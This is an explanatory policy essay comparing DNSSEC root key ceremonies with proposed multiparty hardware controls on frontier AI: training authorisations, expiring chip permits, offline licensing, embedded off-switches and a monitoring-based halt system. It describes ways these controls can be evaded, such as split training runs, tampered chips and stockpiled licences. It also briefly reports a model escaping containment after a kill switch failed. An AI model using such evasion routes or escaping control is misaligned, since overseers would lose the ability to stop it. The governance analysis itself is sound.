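It makes sense to test the model each time the total computation doubles, rather than at equal intervals, because performance tends to improve by a similar proportion with each doubling. If the governments are already familiar with models trained on 4 × 10²⁵ operations, they could test the new one at that point and again at 8 × 10²⁵ and 1.6 × 10²⁶, which fall on days 12, 23 and 46 in the example. The last instalment then covers nearly half the run, and the model may gain an important ability on any day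 of it. Developers also tend to make smaller adjustments to the weights near the end of a run, which often improves the model noticeably, so a test on day 46 may underestimate the finished model's abilities.

Pausing a training run on 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day, assuming a price of $2 per chip per hour. Three pauses of three days each would add about $43 million, or 10%, to the cost of a $432 million run. The developer could avoid most of this by saving a copy of the model on day 40 and letting the governments test it while training continues to day 46. The root zone's signatures similarly overlap so that service continues while they are replaced.

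Approving a run in instalments also creates a political risk. A government that can stop a run after the developer has spent $200 million has far more leverage than one that can only prevent it from starting, and might use that leverage to demand something unrelated to safety. The parties could limit this risk by agreeing before the run which test results would justify a refusal.

### How this compares with a root key ceremony

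Approving training runs resembles the root ceremony much more closely than custody of weights does. The keyholders sign a small piece of data that they can carry on a USB stick and read on a screen. Their signing keys never have to leave their HSMs, and they don't need to hold the model. As in the root ceremony, one session delegates authority for about three months, but to a developer instead of Verisign. The authority expires unless the keyholders renew it.

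The workload is manageable too. In 2024, Belfield wrote that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Five companies with two runs each would need ten authorisation sessions a year, or 40 if every run also had three tests. Since developers plan these runs well ahead, the keyholders can schedule the sessions early, as ICANN does.

Unlike Crypto Officers, the signatories of a training run have no known correct result to compare with, so they can check the hash carefully and still approve a dangerous model. Chip owners are also less willing than resolver operators to have signatures checked, because a developer that has been refused permission would prefer its chips not to check them. Finally, a root signature has no effect after it expires, but a developer keeps the trained model after its training authorisation expires.

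### What exists so far

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and rates each on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Multiparty control of training runs is the only one rated entirely speculative. Ansari found no prototype in April 2026, and none seems to have appeared since. The review lists four unresolved questions, and experience with the root key helps with some of them.

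The first question is how to manage the keys. Signatories could keep their keys much as ICANN does, but they also need a way to replace a stolen key on millions of chips. Petrie and Aarne would let a signed update change the list of signatories, similar to how DNSSEC uses the old root key to authenticate the new one. Under a 4-of-5 rule, however, four governments could use such an update to remove the fifth. Changing the list may therefore need a stricter rule than approving a training run.

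Ansari also asks what happens when a signatory does not respond. If each of five governments has a 10% chance of missing the deadline, a rule requiring all five signatures would fail 41% of the time, and a rule requiring any four would fail 8% of the time. Sastry and colleagues' version, in which everyone must sign, is therefore fragile unless the parties agree on how to treat a missing response. Treating it as consent would keep runs on schedule, but an attacker could get a run approved by cutting off a government's communications.

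Requiring several signatures need not delay a training run much. A chip can check five signatures in well under a second, and governments can spend the weeks they need studying the plan while the developer prepares. The remaining problem is how to choose the signatories, which is a political question that cannot be solved with better hardware.

Ansari's low rating applies to the complete system, and some of its parts are more developed. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written for the highest of RAND's security levels, requires AI chips in the most protected areas to verify that code carries a valid signature before executing it. It also warns that a compromised computer might combine approved pieces of code into a harmful sequence, so it suggests that chips enforce the order of operations too. A single organisation controls these signatures, but chips could be designed to check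 four signatures instead of one.

Other projects record what happened during training. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working system that runs a training job and produces a signed record, including hashes that let outsiders check the files involved. It handles only small jobs, such as sorting images or predicting values in a table. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* explains why such records have to be made during training. Training involves random variation, so repeating it does not give the same weights, and repeating a large run would cost too much anyway. The Institute's proof of concept uses the security features of modern hardware to certify each step. Both systems could show afterwards that a developer kept to an authorisation, but neither would stop a developer from training without one.

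Governments will also want to check claims about data and code that developers want to keep secret. Lawfare reports a demonstration by OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which the parties inspected a program together and then ran it on private data from more than one of them. Sastry and colleagues hoped that zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, might make such checks possible without special hardware. According to the Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, these proofs still require far too much computation for AI.

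There are also more basic gaps. An AI chip takes its instructions from an ordinary processor, so a full check has to cover both. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Orenbach and colleagues, July 2026) stated that no existing approach could attest to what the two had executed together. The paper dealt with safety-critical equipment that has built-in computers, but a training cluster divides the work between processors in the same way.

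### Chips already in use

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a manufacturer would need one to four years to add guarantee processors to all its leading designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for the most advanced training. If a manufacturer started today, this process would finish between 2030 and 2034. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports expert estimates for hardware that rival states could rely on, ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

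Older chips are less of a problem here than they are with stolen weights. In the earlier example, 50,000 unrestricted chips remained, and a thief needed eight to run a stolen model. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 58 days on all 50,000, but someone would first have to collect them from their owners and find a building with enough power. With a tenth of the chips, the run would take 19 months.

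Petrie and Aarne also look for ways to adapt existing chips. The most promising is to replace the network card that connects a chip to the rest of the cluster, since a large run needs the network. Updating the firmware, the built-in software that controls a device, would be faster still, because many chips already accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. An attacker with physical access may be able to bypass that check with a precisely timed change in voltage.

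Cloud companies could begin without any new hardware. The UN board describes a system in which developers notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company that rents out the chips confirms the notification before granting access. Making the company wait for four governments' signatures instead of a notification would be a small step. This would work for developers that rent their chips. A developer with its own data centres would be checking its own permission, so the governments would need inspectors on site, a measure Ansari rates as currently deployable.

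### Training spread across several sites

A rule that applies only to large runs gives developers a reason to make one large run look like several small ones. The 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in the example exceed the limit of 10²⁶, but if the chips were split among four sites, with 25,000 at each, every site would perform fewer than 8 × 10²⁵. If the sites trained copies of the same model and regularly averaged the results, they could produce a model close to the one a single large run would have produced.

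Training a model across distant sites used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data constantly. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. The sites in one of these runs, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Sending a terabyte of weights in that time would require about 3.5 gigabits a second, which a normal data centre connection can carry. Nobody yet knows whether such methods can produce models that match the best ones.

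Petrie and Aarne's lists of contributing chips would expose the connection, since every exchange between sites would include the full count of those chips. To hide it, the developer would have to tamper with the chips that pass data between sites. O'Gara and colleagues warn that tampering with a few might be enough, because those few could secretly bring in the averaged results for all the others. Random inspection is unlikely to catch so few. If inspectors examine one chip in every thousand, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered chips, but only a 1% chance of finding one of ten.

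Requiring an authorisation for every job on every chip would remove the incentive to split runs, wherever the chips were. Governments would have to automate the process, because it would involve millions of authorisations.

### Abilities gained after the main run

A developer that follows every rule can still fine-tune the model after the approved run without collecting more signatures. Ansari notes that fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the computing power of the original training. In the example, 1% is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the amount that requires signatures. The developer could also use the finished model's answers to train smaller models, each far below the limit.

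The limit weakens over time. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, a developer could match the example model two years later with 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations and would not need anyone's approval.

Governments could close part of this gap by also requiring authorisation to train the model further. The guarantee processors could sign a record of the computing power used in training and attach it to the finished weights, and other chips could block further training of those weights without fresh signatures. This would create many more requests for signatures, most of them for harmless changes such as teaching the model a company's house style. It would also not stop a developer from letting the model work longer on each problem, which can improve its answers considerably. That involves no training,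 so only a control on running the model could prevent it.

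## Shutdown keys and permits that expire

Approving a training run gives keyholders no say over what the finished model does. To control a running system, they need a way to stop it, and there are two basic designs. With a stop command, the system runs until enough keyholders sign an order to halt it. With an expiring permit, the system halts unless enough keyholders sign a new permit before the current one expires.

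Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that the world should build an "Off Switch" for AI, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier AI work on demand, before it agrees to use one. They think the current course is highly likely to end in human extinction, but they expect the same powers to help against terrorism and other threats that worry people who don't share that fear. The choice between a command and a permit for the switch depends largely on what should happen when keyholders do nothing.

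### When nobody signs

A stop command works only if it reaches the machine. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection. Smuggled chips could easily be in this situation. An expiring permit still works on them, because they halt when no message arrives. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that a train driver must keep holding.

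Requiring more signatures for a permit, unlike for a shutdown key, makes a system easier to stop. It also makes it harder to keep the system running improperly. If m of n keyholders must sign for the system to continue, any n − m + 1 of them can stop it by refusing, because only m − 1 are left to sign. Under a 5-of-7 rule any three can stop the system, and under a 3-of-3 rule any one can.

Three of seven keyholders can halt the system either by refusing to sign a permit that needs five signatures or by signing a stop command that needs three. The two schemes differ when some keyholders cannot be reached, because a missing signature has the same effect as a vote to stop under the permit and a vote to continue under the command. Suppose four keyholders want the system to continue, one wants it to stop, and two cannot be found. The permit lapses because only four keyholders sign it. Under the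 other scheme, only one keyholder signs the stop command, so it fails and the system keeps running.

A saboteur who cuts the keyholders' communications can shut down a system that needs fresh permits to keep running, or prevent the shutdown of a system that runs until it receives a stop command.

### How root signatures run out

The root key's signatures work like permits that expire. The last signature for each quarter stays valid about ten days into the next quarter. If ICANN failed to produce signatures for a new quarter, Verisign could keep publishing the old key set for those ten days. After that, every validating resolver would reject the key set and every answer that depends on it.

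CircleID (2017) described the same effect on a smaller scale when ICANN postponed its first root key replacement. Resolvers that knew only the old key, 6 to 8% of those reporting, would have been unable to look up any domain names until somebody corrected their settings. An expired root signature would do this to all validating resolvers at about the same time. In a hospital, the example BTW Media uses for a similar failure, staff would find that websites, email and online records had stopped working.

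The threshold rule gives the outside Crypto Officers only a weak veto over the root. Any five of the seven at a site could block a 3-of-7 ceremony there, but ICANN could use the other site, which has its own officers, or have staff drill open the deposit boxes. This makes sense for the root because nearly everyone wants it to keep working, and nobody uses the expiry date to turn off the domain name system. An AI permit, however, is meant to let keyholders refuse, so a recovery procedure that lets staff sign without them would defeat its purpose.

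If root signatures expired, resolver operators could get back online by switching off validation, though this would weaken their protection against forged answers. In 2020, ICANN's board planned to recommend this as its last resort. Chip owners would not have this option, because a permit check they could switch off would be useless as a control. An accidental lapse would therefore be much harder to work around.

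### Three signatures a week for every chip

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed an expiring permit for AI hardware in *d/acc* (2025). Industrial AI machines would contain a trusted chip that lets them keep running only if it receives a signature from each of three major international bodies every week. At least one of the bodies would have no military affiliation. Consumer hardware would be exempt.

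Buterin would turn to this only if legal liability for AI harms proved too weak. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. Until then, he argues, having the ability to pause would do developers little harm.

The signatures would not name a device, so the bodies could not authorise one device without authorising all of them. The bodies might also have to publish each signature on a blockchain, so that nobody could issue one in secret. Buterin considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and expects governments to exempt them from ordinary safety rules. Because the same signatures would authorise every device, a government would have no practical way to exempt its military.

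Under the threshold rule, each of the three bodies could halt every governed machine in the world by declining to sign. Each could also do so by accident. If each body independently misses 1% of weeks, and the scheme allows no retries or grace period, the chance of at least one lapse in a year is

1 − 0.99³ˣ⁵² = 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁶ ≈ 79%.

On average there would be about 1.5 lapses a year. If a lapse lasted a week and idled five million AI chips worth $2 an hour each, it would waste $1.7 billion of computing time, not counting losses to anyone who relied on the machines. (All these inputs are illustrative.) To bring the chance of a lapse down to 1% a year, each body could miss only about one week in 15,500, or one week in 300 years, which is longer than most institutions have existed.

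### Trading reliability against delay

The simplest remedy for accidental lapses is a grace period, during which the chips keep running after a permit expires. The bodies could also sign permits some weeks ahead and leave the spares with someone who releases them if a signing session fails. Both remedies make accidental lapses rarer but also delay a deliberate shutdown.

The figures below use the same 3-of-3 rule and 1% rate of missed weeks. They assume that each week is independent and that the bodies replace any used spares when they next sign.

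| Allowance | Chance of a lapse in a year | Time from refusal to stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 0 to 7 days |
| One week's grace | 4.3% | 7 to 14 days |
| Two weeks' grace | 0.13% | 14 to 21 days |
| Four spare signatures | About one in a million | 28 to 35 days |

The lower rows are too optimistic because a real problem can last for weeks. A body that loses its offices to a flood, or its staff to a budget dispute, may miss four weeks in a row. If each of the three bodies has a 4% chance per year of losing a whole month, there is an 11.5% chance per year that at least one does, and two weeks' grace would not prevent the resulting lapse. Four spare signatures might prevent it, but they could also let an AI system run for another month after the bodies had decided to stop it.

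The custodian of spare signatures can destroy them, which is an advantage over a grace period. ICANN kept similar control over the signatures from its pandemic ceremony of April 2020. It sent Verisign the last batch on 16 November, 46 days before the quarter they covered (Pavez 2020), and could have withheld them if something had gone wrong before then. But spare signatures need as much protection as the keys, because whoever holds them can release them.

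A better way to gain reliability is to renew permits well before they expire. If each permit lasts seven days and the bodies sign a new one every day, the system lapses only after seven failed days in a row. A refusal then takes effect after six to seven days, which is slower than the current average of three and a half days but no slower than the current maximum. The root zone's overlapping signatures work on the same principle. But the bodies would have to sign 365 times a year, which practically requires automatic signing.

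Changing the threshold can help without adding delay. The last column below assumes that a real danger has appeared and that each body independently has a 50% chance of recognising it and refusing to sign.

| Rule for continuing | Refusals that stop it | Accidental lapse in a year | Stops a real danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 1 | 79% | 88% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 1.5% | 50% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 0.05% | 50% |
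| 4-of-5 | 2 | 5% | 81% |
| 5-of-7 | 3 | 0.18% | 77% |

Moving from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 nearly eliminates accidental lapses but makes a deliberate stop much less likely. If only one of the three bodies is independent of the military, the other two could also keep the chips running without it, undoing a safeguard that Buterin wanted. Larger groups with a high threshold do better. A 5-of-7 rule is almost as likely as 3-of-3 to stop a real danger but would lapse by accident only about once in 570 years. These comparisons hold, as with any threshold, only if the bodies fail independently.

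### Licences that a chip counts down

If a chip's owner can set back its clock, the signature on a weekly permit will stay valid forever. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, avoids this problem by measuring work instead of time. The design is a minimal version of offline licensing, which earlier researchers had proposed as a way to disable smuggled or stolen chips.

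1. A regulator signs a small file, the licence, that contains a chip's identity, a licence number and a number of clock cycles.
2. When the chip starts, it checks the signature, its own identity and whether the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. It permanently records the number, so that the owner cannot use the licence again, and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. It counts down the allowance as it works. At zero it halts until it receives another licence.

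Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.65 billion cycles a second, a realistic speed for an AI chip, the licence lasts almost exactly a week. The owner forfeits any unused cycles when the chip loses power, so frequent restarts would waste cycles.

Because each licence names a chip, a regulator can cut off one smuggler and leave everyone else's chips running. Buterin's all-or-nothing signature cannot do that, so a smuggled chip would keep working as long as its owner could download each week's signature. But regulators who can select chips can also grant exemptions, or switch off one country's data centres during a trade dispute.

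Offline licensing could come soon because it might need only new firmware. Petrie estimated in April 2024 that developers could produce a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and could deploy it within a year. A version built into new hardware would take two to four years. Based on public documents, Nvidia's H100 appeared to have the necessary security features already. These estimates are rough because chip makers do not publish the relevant details. The firmware version would also remain vulnerable to physical attacks.

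How the chip records used licences could determine how fast a halt takes effect. To prevent reuse, it might permanently burn a tiny fuse for each licence, and Petrie thinks a current chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and a five-year working life, each licence would have to last at least 18 days. Weekly licences would need about 260 fuses.

Owners could also save up licences. If a company kept some of its chips switched off for ten weeks but went on collecting their licences, those chips could run for ten weeks after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. Petrie proposes that the regulator demand a signed report from each chip, showing that it has used its old licences, before issuing more. Buterin's scheme would have the same weakness if its chips counted work and accepted old signatures in sequence.

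Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could produce licences for any chip. Petrie suggests that each licence could require signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds. With nine regulators, like the nine governments in MacAskill's plan, a two-thirds rule would let any four stop a chip from continuing to run by refusing to sign its licence.

### Thousands of small locks

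Petrie's later design deals with physical attacks by spreading the check across the whole chip. In FlexHEG designs, one guarded processor does the checking, so an attacker has a single target. An embedded off-switch consists of thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, each controlling a simple operation the chip needs. One block might handle part of the addition, and another might direct data left or right.

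Each block's allowance is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner sends to the keyholders. They sign the number and return the result as a licence. The block checks the signature, increases its allowance and lets its part of the chip work until the allowance runs out. A licence is valid for only one random number, so the owner cannot use it twice or store it for a chip that is switched off.

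To use a chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. If the attacker could bypass each block with 99.9% reliability, and the attempts were independent, they would bypass all 10,000 on only about one chip in 22,000. A design flaw shared by all the blocks would remove this advantage, so Petrie recommends putting several different designs on the same chip, including some that do not use ordinary public-key cryptography.

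Each circuit block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. But like guarantee processors, the blocks would take years to reach most of the chips in use. In April 2026 Ansari rated embedded off-switches as requiring research and development, a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes.

The number of signatures is a bigger obstacle to shared control. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. People in a room with smartcards could not sign that many, so the keyholders' computers would have to sign automatically with keys that stay online. Buterin's scheme needs only one message a week for the whole world. Keyholders could sign it in something close to a root key ceremony,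 although they would have to hold 52 ceremonies a year.

Embedded off-switches would also make lost or stolen keys much more serious than in DNSSEC. Petrie would build the keyholders' public keys permanently into the circuits, to reduce the risk of faulty or malicious settings. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the private keys, all the chips would stop for good. An attacker who stole enough keys could license chips indefinitely. The recommended precautions include HSMs, a quorum of independent parties, backups in several places and different keys for different batches of chips. Manufacturers could include spare public keys from the start, but nobody can add one to a finished chip. In DNSSEC, ICANN can introduce a new root key through the network.

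### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

Permits that last for days expire too late to stop a model that is doing damage now. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described an internal system that tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Control Room works. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model being trained. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job directly by sending the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and rejects the request if Control Room has marked the job as stopped. The software caches recent permissions, so a pause can take up to 35 seconds to take effect.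 OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

If Control Room fails, or someone shuts it down or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room recovers. Control Room works like a permit that lasts at most 35 seconds and renews automatically, rather than like a stop command. 凤凰网 reports that Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs and that the company is extending it to others. Public services run on a separate, more centralised system with its own emergency procedures.

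A root ceremony is far slower, even with everyone already in the building. At the November 2026 session, 85 minutes passed between the opening and the first signing run, about 145 times as long as a 35-second halt. With Buterin's weekly permits, a refusal would take effect after three and a half days on average. At 50 tokens a second, one copy of a model produces 1,750 tokens in 35 seconds and about 15 million in three and a half days. A large service runs many thousands of copies.

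OpenAI can act this quickly because it needs nobody else's consent and lets software make some of the decisions. For the same reason, Control Room protects against a misbehaving model much better than against a company that does not want to stop. A permit from outside keyholders protects against such a company because it would expire within days, even if the operator ignored the danger or disabled its own switch. The keyholders would not have to be reachable at all hours, as they would if they were responsible for stopping the model within minutes.

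### Accidental stops and missed ones

Control Room follows some troubling incidents. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (September 2026) reported that a kill switch at the company had failed. Such failures are the reason to build systems that stop by default, but those systems will also stop when nothing is wrong.

Which threshold people should prefer depends largely on how they weigh accidental lapses against failures to stop a real danger. On the earlier assumptions, a 3-of-3 rule causes about 1.5 more accidental lapses a year than a 4-of-5 rule, but it stops a real danger 88% of the time instead of 81%. If each lapse costs $1.7 billion, the 3-of-3 rule is worth having only if the dangers it might stop would otherwise do more than about $40 billion of harm in an average year. A 1% annual chance of a $4 trillion disaster would be at that break-even point.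 Barnett and Scher, who fear extinction, would presumably accept many outages. A company whose machines had already stopped twice that year would probably lobby for longer permits and a generous grace period, and governments might well agree.

Much of the harm from a lapse would fall on the people who depend on the machines. If a hospital uses an AI service to read scans, an all-or-nothing lapse would shut that service down along with everything else. The international bodies could not exempt the hospital, because their signatures do not name devices. Device-specific licences would allow an exemption, but other operators would then have a reason to run their work through a hospital's account.

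Chips could slow down instead of stopping. Ansari describes a version of offline licensing in which an expired licence reduces a chip to 1% of its normal performance. This 99% cut is at the top of Buterin's range, but a cluster of 100,000 chips would still do as much work as 1,000 chips at full speed. An answer that normally takes five seconds would take more than eight minutes, which may be acceptable for a routine scan but not for a patient in an emergency. A hospital that cannot wait should keep a smaller model on its own exempt hardware, or staff who can do the work without one, and should test that backup in advance.

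Coercion is harder to guard against, because anyone who can block a permit can demand something in return for letting it through. Under 3-of-3, a government that hosts one of the bodies could stop the world's industrial AI by arresting a few officials or seizing one HSM. Under 5-of-7, it would need to influence three bodies. Ansari considers geopolitical leverage the main objection to remote disablement, and expects many states to find remote disablement unacceptable if one authority controls it.

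Buterin's all-or-nothing rule provides some protection, since a government that blocked the signatures would also stop its own chips. The rule would deter the United States, with its many data centres, far more than a country with few AI chips. It would hardly deter a state that had secretly found a way to unlock the chips. With device-specific licences, a coalition that controlled enough signatures could shut down a rival's chips and keep its own running, so states would have a stronger reason to fight over the keys.

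Under the same rule, anyone trying to coerce keyholders into keeping the chips running despite a danger needs m signatures, which means three under 3-of-3 and five under 5-of-7. Permits may suit frightened keyholders better than stop orders do, because withholding a signature may be easier than openly signing an order, and a missed deadline can pass for a technical problem.

### Copies on other machines

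Neither design can stop a model on hardware outside its control. Control Room can refuse output to jobs on OpenAI's research infrastructure, but it has no effect on a copy of the weights on a rented server elsewhere. A permit system would stop a stolen copy on any chip that checks permits, along with every other model on those chips, but it would not affect older chips without the check, consumer hardware or machines whose owners had disabled the check.

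Buterin's target of a 90 to 99% reduction already allows for this. The scheme is meant to slow down very large training runs and the running of vast numbers of copies, and the remaining chips, scattered among many owners, could not easily support either. A thief could still run a stolen model on a small scale.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) treats offline licensing as only one part of a global "pause button". The proposal combines licensing with other hardware limits, a registry that tracks chips from the factory onwards, customer checks, and export and production controls. The paper compares these technical, tracking and legal measures to the legs of a tripod, which falls over if one is missing. It also acknowledges that some of the hardware measures are not ready to deploy.

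Even a complete system would help for only a limited time. Buterin calls the hardware pause a temporary stopgap because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. Extending the permits to laptops would close that gap, but it would also let a few international bodies switch off everybody's computer. He considers the nuisance of fetching a signature every week an advantage, since it would make people resist that extension.

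## Who holds the keys and what they can judge

Training authorisations, weekly permits and split decryption keys all need keyholders. For the DNSSEC root key, ICANN gives part of that job to unpaid volunteers from the internet's technical community, who check a procedure but don't decide what the root zone contains. Keyholders for AI would have to make much harder decisions, so their expertise and their right to decide would matter more.

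### What a Crypto Officer can refuse

According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, a Crypto Officer's duties are to bring a deposit box key, watch the ceremony, comment during it, and afterwards tell the wider technical community whether staff conducted it properly. Davies says that anyone with a concern can interject, and that participants debrief after each ceremony to find improvements. One small result, according to APNIC, was a plastic shield that stops people from inspecting the contacts on memory cards.

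An officer who sees a broken seal or a hash that does not match can refuse to take part. If only the minimum three officers are present, one refusal stops the ceremony for that day. If more are present, staff can continue with the others, but the objection will be on the recording.

The ceremony has no step at which an officer could object to the root zone's contents. In February 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's government asked ICANN to revoke .ru, Russia's top-level domain. ICANN's chief executive declined, saying ICANN had to remain neutral. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, the public list of current and former keyholders, shows that Dmitry Burkov of Russia was a Crypto Officer at the time. The role gave Burkov and the other thirteen officers no say in the decision, because Verisign signs the part of the zone that contains the .ru entry.

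### How IANA chooses and replaces them

Anyone without ties to ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign can volunteer by submitting a statement of interest. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* asks for integrity, sound judgement and an understanding of the domain name system, but says strong technical knowledge is not the main factor. IANA's staff review the statements when a place opens and try to keep the group diverse in geography, culture and experience. Candidates then go through a background check, which ICANN says covers employment, references and, where the law allows, credit records. ICANN repeats the check at least every five years.

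The 14 Crypto Officers come from 13 countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka, and IANA lists only one under the United States. With the seven Recovery Key Share Holders, there are 21 volunteers from 17 countries. IANA publishes their names but keeps its discussions about candidates confidential, so outsiders cannot see whom it passed over.

IANA can dismiss a Crypto Officer who attends no ceremony in a year, and can retire one who has served for more than five years. Three of the current officers have served longer than that, including Subramanian Moonesamy of Mauritius, who has served since 2010. The share holders have no term limit, and three of them have also served since 2010.

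IANA retires at most one long-serving officer per regular ceremony, to preserve experience. The limit also slows any attempt to install compliant officers. Activating an HSM takes three officers from one site, so a manager replacing them this way would need at least three ceremonies there. Each site normally hosts two a year, so this would take about a year, and every new name would appear on the public list.

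### One organisation in one country

The representatives check whether staff follow the rules, but they do not set the rules. IANA's *KSK Emergency Rollover Plan v3.7* has a committee of people from ICANN and its affiliate approve all critical decisions about the root key. The committee also controls the practice statement. It invites suggestions and gives public notice of important amendments, but it alone decides which ones are important enough, and it can adopt urgent security changes at once. In 2020, ICANN revised the statement to allow more flexibility in a disaster, then held the ceremony without outside representatives in the room.

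ICANN designed the roles so that, if 5% of trusted people are dishonest, the chance of finding a group willing to collude would be less than one in a million. With one administrator and one witness on duty, and two possible controllers for each safe, the chance is about one in 11 million. That calculation assumes that each person's honesty is independent. But the administrator, the witness and the safe controllers all work for ICANN or its affiliate. If there is a 5% chance that a dishonest manager could direct all of them, the chance of collusion rises to about one in 5,300, because only the three Crypto Officers still have to be corrupted separately. In April 2020, when staff also held the officers' credentials, the chance would have been 5% on the same assumption.

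The other limit is that both sites are in the United States. IANA expects representatives to keep a US visa if they need one, so that they can attend an emergency ceremony 48 to 72 hours after its announcement. If the US government stopped admitting foreigners, most of the Crypto Officers could not do their job. The representative writing for APNIC has suggested additional facilities, perhaps near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore. Davies pointed out in 2020 that more sites would cost more, give attackers more targets, and leave each site unused for longer, which creates more opportunity for secret tampering. With a ceremony every three months, four sites taking turns would each go a year between ceremonies.

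The root can tolerate these weaknesses because, as Davies explains, its controls are designed mainly to expose misuse, after which ICANN can replace the key. But keyholders deciding whether to release a model's weights need to judge correctly before the release.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about 400,000 ether, a cryptocurrency, worth roughly $1.5 billion, from the exchange Bybit. The FBI blamed North Korea. Bybit kept the ether in a wallet that required signatures from several authorised people for any transfer, including its chief executive, Ben Zhou.

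The thieves emptied Bybit's wallet without stealing the signers' keys. They broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, whose website Bybit used to prepare transactions, and used that access to change the website's code. The website then showed the signers what appeared to be a routine transfer between two of Bybit's own wallets, but sent their signing devices an instruction to replace the program controlling the wallet with one written by the thieves. The devices displayed this instruction in a form that people could not easily read, and the signers approved it. Their signatures were genuine, so the blockchain accepted the transaction, which gave the thieves control of the wallet. Within minutes of emptying it, they had restored the website's original code.

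Bybit had divided the capability to move the money without properly dividing the judgement about whether to move it, a distinction BTW Media makes when discussing the root key. Requiring several credentials divides capability, because nobody can act alone. Dividing judgement requires at least one person who can challenge whether the action should happen, with access to the evidence, enough competence to spot a mismatch, and protection from retaliation. Any of Bybit's signers could have refused, but they all relied on the same website to see what they were signing.

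At a root ceremony, the Verisign employee reads out the hash of the file that Verisign sent so everyone can compare it with the one on the screen. A Bybit signer could have made a similar check by calculating the expected transaction on a separate computer and comparing it with what the signing device received. The fraud was detectable because a correct transaction existed and the devices showed a different one.

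### What METR saw at Anthropic

A keyholder deciding whether a training run or a release is safe has no correct answer to check their judgment against. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is still no accepted way to measure the risk that more capable AI systems will try to escape human control. Companies report test results, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra also thinks most of the companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute.

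Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and their risks. METR's recent work at Anthropic shows how much effort even one narrow question takes. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They spent the equivalent of about 28 weeks of one person's work trying to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not whether a particular model was safe to release.

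People judging AI progress may have to choose between two plausible readings of the same data, which a Crypto Officer comparing two hashes never has to do. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of a combined index of test scores, progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR said Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other developers' models.

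Readers of the public report have much less evidence than METR had. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its overall conclusions, say that they depended on redacted evidence, and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. Anthropic's reason is serious, because details that helped its rivals move faster could add to the danger that METR was trying to measure.

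Redaction makes it difficult for several keyholders to judge independently. Suppose four governments read METR's public report and sign a permit because they trust its conclusion. Their signatures add no new judgement, much like those of Bybit's signers, who all relied on the same screen. To judge for itself, each government would need confidential access to the underlying data, and its citizens would still be unable to tell whether it had judged well.

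Cotra proposes publishing as much of the evidence as possible so that outside scientists can form their own views. This would also help people judge the evaluators and make it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. A workable compromise might let every keyholder see everything and the public see enough to know which questions the keyholders asked and where they disagreed.

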